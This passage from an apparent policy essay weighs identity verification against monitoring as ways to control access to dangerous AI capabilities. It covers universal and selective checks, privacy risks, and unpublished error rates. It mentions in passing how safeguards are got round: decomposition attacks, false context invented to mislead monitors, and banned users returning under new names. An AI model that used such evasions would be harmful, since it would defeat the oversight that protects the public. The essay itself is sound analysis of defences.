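The loss of privacy is harder to measure. People tell AI models about their health, legal problems and politics, and universal verification would connect those conversations to their legal names. Many Claude users objected to Persona in particular. Gizmodo reports that researchers had found Persona checking people's biometric data against government watchlists, and that the chat platform Discord then dropped a plan to use it for age checks.

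Anthropic says that Persona, not Anthropic, stores the images, that neither company may use them for marketing, and that Anthropic does not train models on them. Storing documents separately from conversations reduces what a thief could learn from a single breach, but the documents could still be stolen, and users can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at a supplier might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs.

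Universal checks would also do nothing to stop an insider who passes them honestly.

### Checks only for dangerous capabilities

Wybitul proposes asking for verification only when a user wants restricted information. In biology, for example, basic knowledge would be open to everyone, moderate-risk laboratory protocols would require an ID, and the most sensitive topics would require a biosafety certificate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly suggests limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses.

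An optional identity check has a clear advantage where a model would otherwise refuse to answer. Users who decline the check are no worse off, and those who pass it can get an answer. Daybreak largely follows this pattern, because ordinary users keep the standard models. The case is weaker if a provider puts existing functions behind a check, because users who decline it then lose access to them.

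Wybitul estimates that even a crude system which demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But the share of users who meet the check could be much larger. If every user asked 100 questions and topics were spread at random, the share who met it at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.0085)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 57%

Questions about pathogens probably come mostly from a small group of biologists and students, so the share of users who ask them should be far lower than their share of queries. To check this, the provider would need to count users as well as queries.

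Selective checks depend on reliably separating ordinary requests from restricted ones. If the restricted category is too narrow, decomposition attacks get through, and if it is too broad, the checks become almost universal. Wybitul also warns that some countries have no equivalent of the required certificates, which would exclude legitimate researchers. His paper proposes a design but does not test it, so it supports the reasoning behind selective checks better than the confident claim in its title.

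People can also trust a certificate too much. It shows that someone has had training, and a trained insider may be more dangerous than an untrained outsider. For cyber models, selective checks are still easier to justify than universal ones, because only people who want extra access have to give up privacy, and there are fewer identity documents to steal.

### Signals and monitoring without documents

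A provider could leave ordinary use anonymous and look for harmful behaviour instead. This protects people who have good reasons not to give their names, such as a journalist who asks about a government's surveillance methods. It also relies on what users ask the model to do, which is the closest evidence of their purpose. Anthropic used requests, payments and infrastructure to expose the distillation campaigns, without having the operators' identity documents.

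Monitoring can continue after sign-up, when a document check is already out of date. It may reveal that an account has changed hands or that a trusted employee has started to attack strangers' systems. OpenAI monitors all its users partly for this reason, so its document checks supplement monitoring.

However, monitoring often works only after the model has answered. MiniMax had already collected millions of answers when Anthropic acted. Someone who needs one exploit may get it in an afternoon, and if the provider closes her account without knowing who she is, she may return under another name. Wybitul also objects that the provider has to infer the context from what the user writes, and a malicious user can invent a false one.

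Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because a system must examine the requests. A customer may prefer showing a passport once to having software inspect every prompt for years. OpenAI wants both identity checks and monitoring for users of its most permissive models, and it may limit access for customers who ask it to retain none of their data.

### Error rates that nobody has published

OpenAI reports to a tenth of a percentage point how often GPT-5.6-Cyber completes a dangerous request, but it has published no comparable figure for how often its identity checks admit the wrong person. The Next Web observes that OpenAI's framework for assessing risk governs what a model can do, not who gets access to it. The framework can delay a model that is too capable, but it sets no maximum error rate for identity checks.

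At least three rates matter. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of ineligible applicants whom the check admits, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of eligible applicants whom it refuses. The third is the rate of misuse among approved users, since a correctly identified person can still misuse the capability. Neither company has published any of these rates for its document checks, and they cannot be calculated from Anthropic's appeal figures, which combine too many kinds of ban.

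The companies could measure some of this. An AI provider could recruit volunteers to act as stand-ins, with the consent of everyone involved, and count how many pass. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest false acceptance rate *r* consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

With 300 failed attempts, *r* is about 1%. To show the rate was below one in a thousand, the provider would need about 3,000 failed attempts. The test would cover only the tricks the volunteers tried, and a skilled intelligence service might know others.

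False rejections are easier to study, because refused applicants have a reason to complain. But OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what the system checks, but it also means a wrongly refused defender cannot find out what to correct. OpenAI could publish the number of applications, refusals and successful reapplications for each tier without revealing how the checks work.

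Misuse among approved users is the hardest to count. A provider can record the requests its monitors catch, but it will not learn of every vulnerability that a verified customer finds and keeps secret, even if it knows exactly who held each account.
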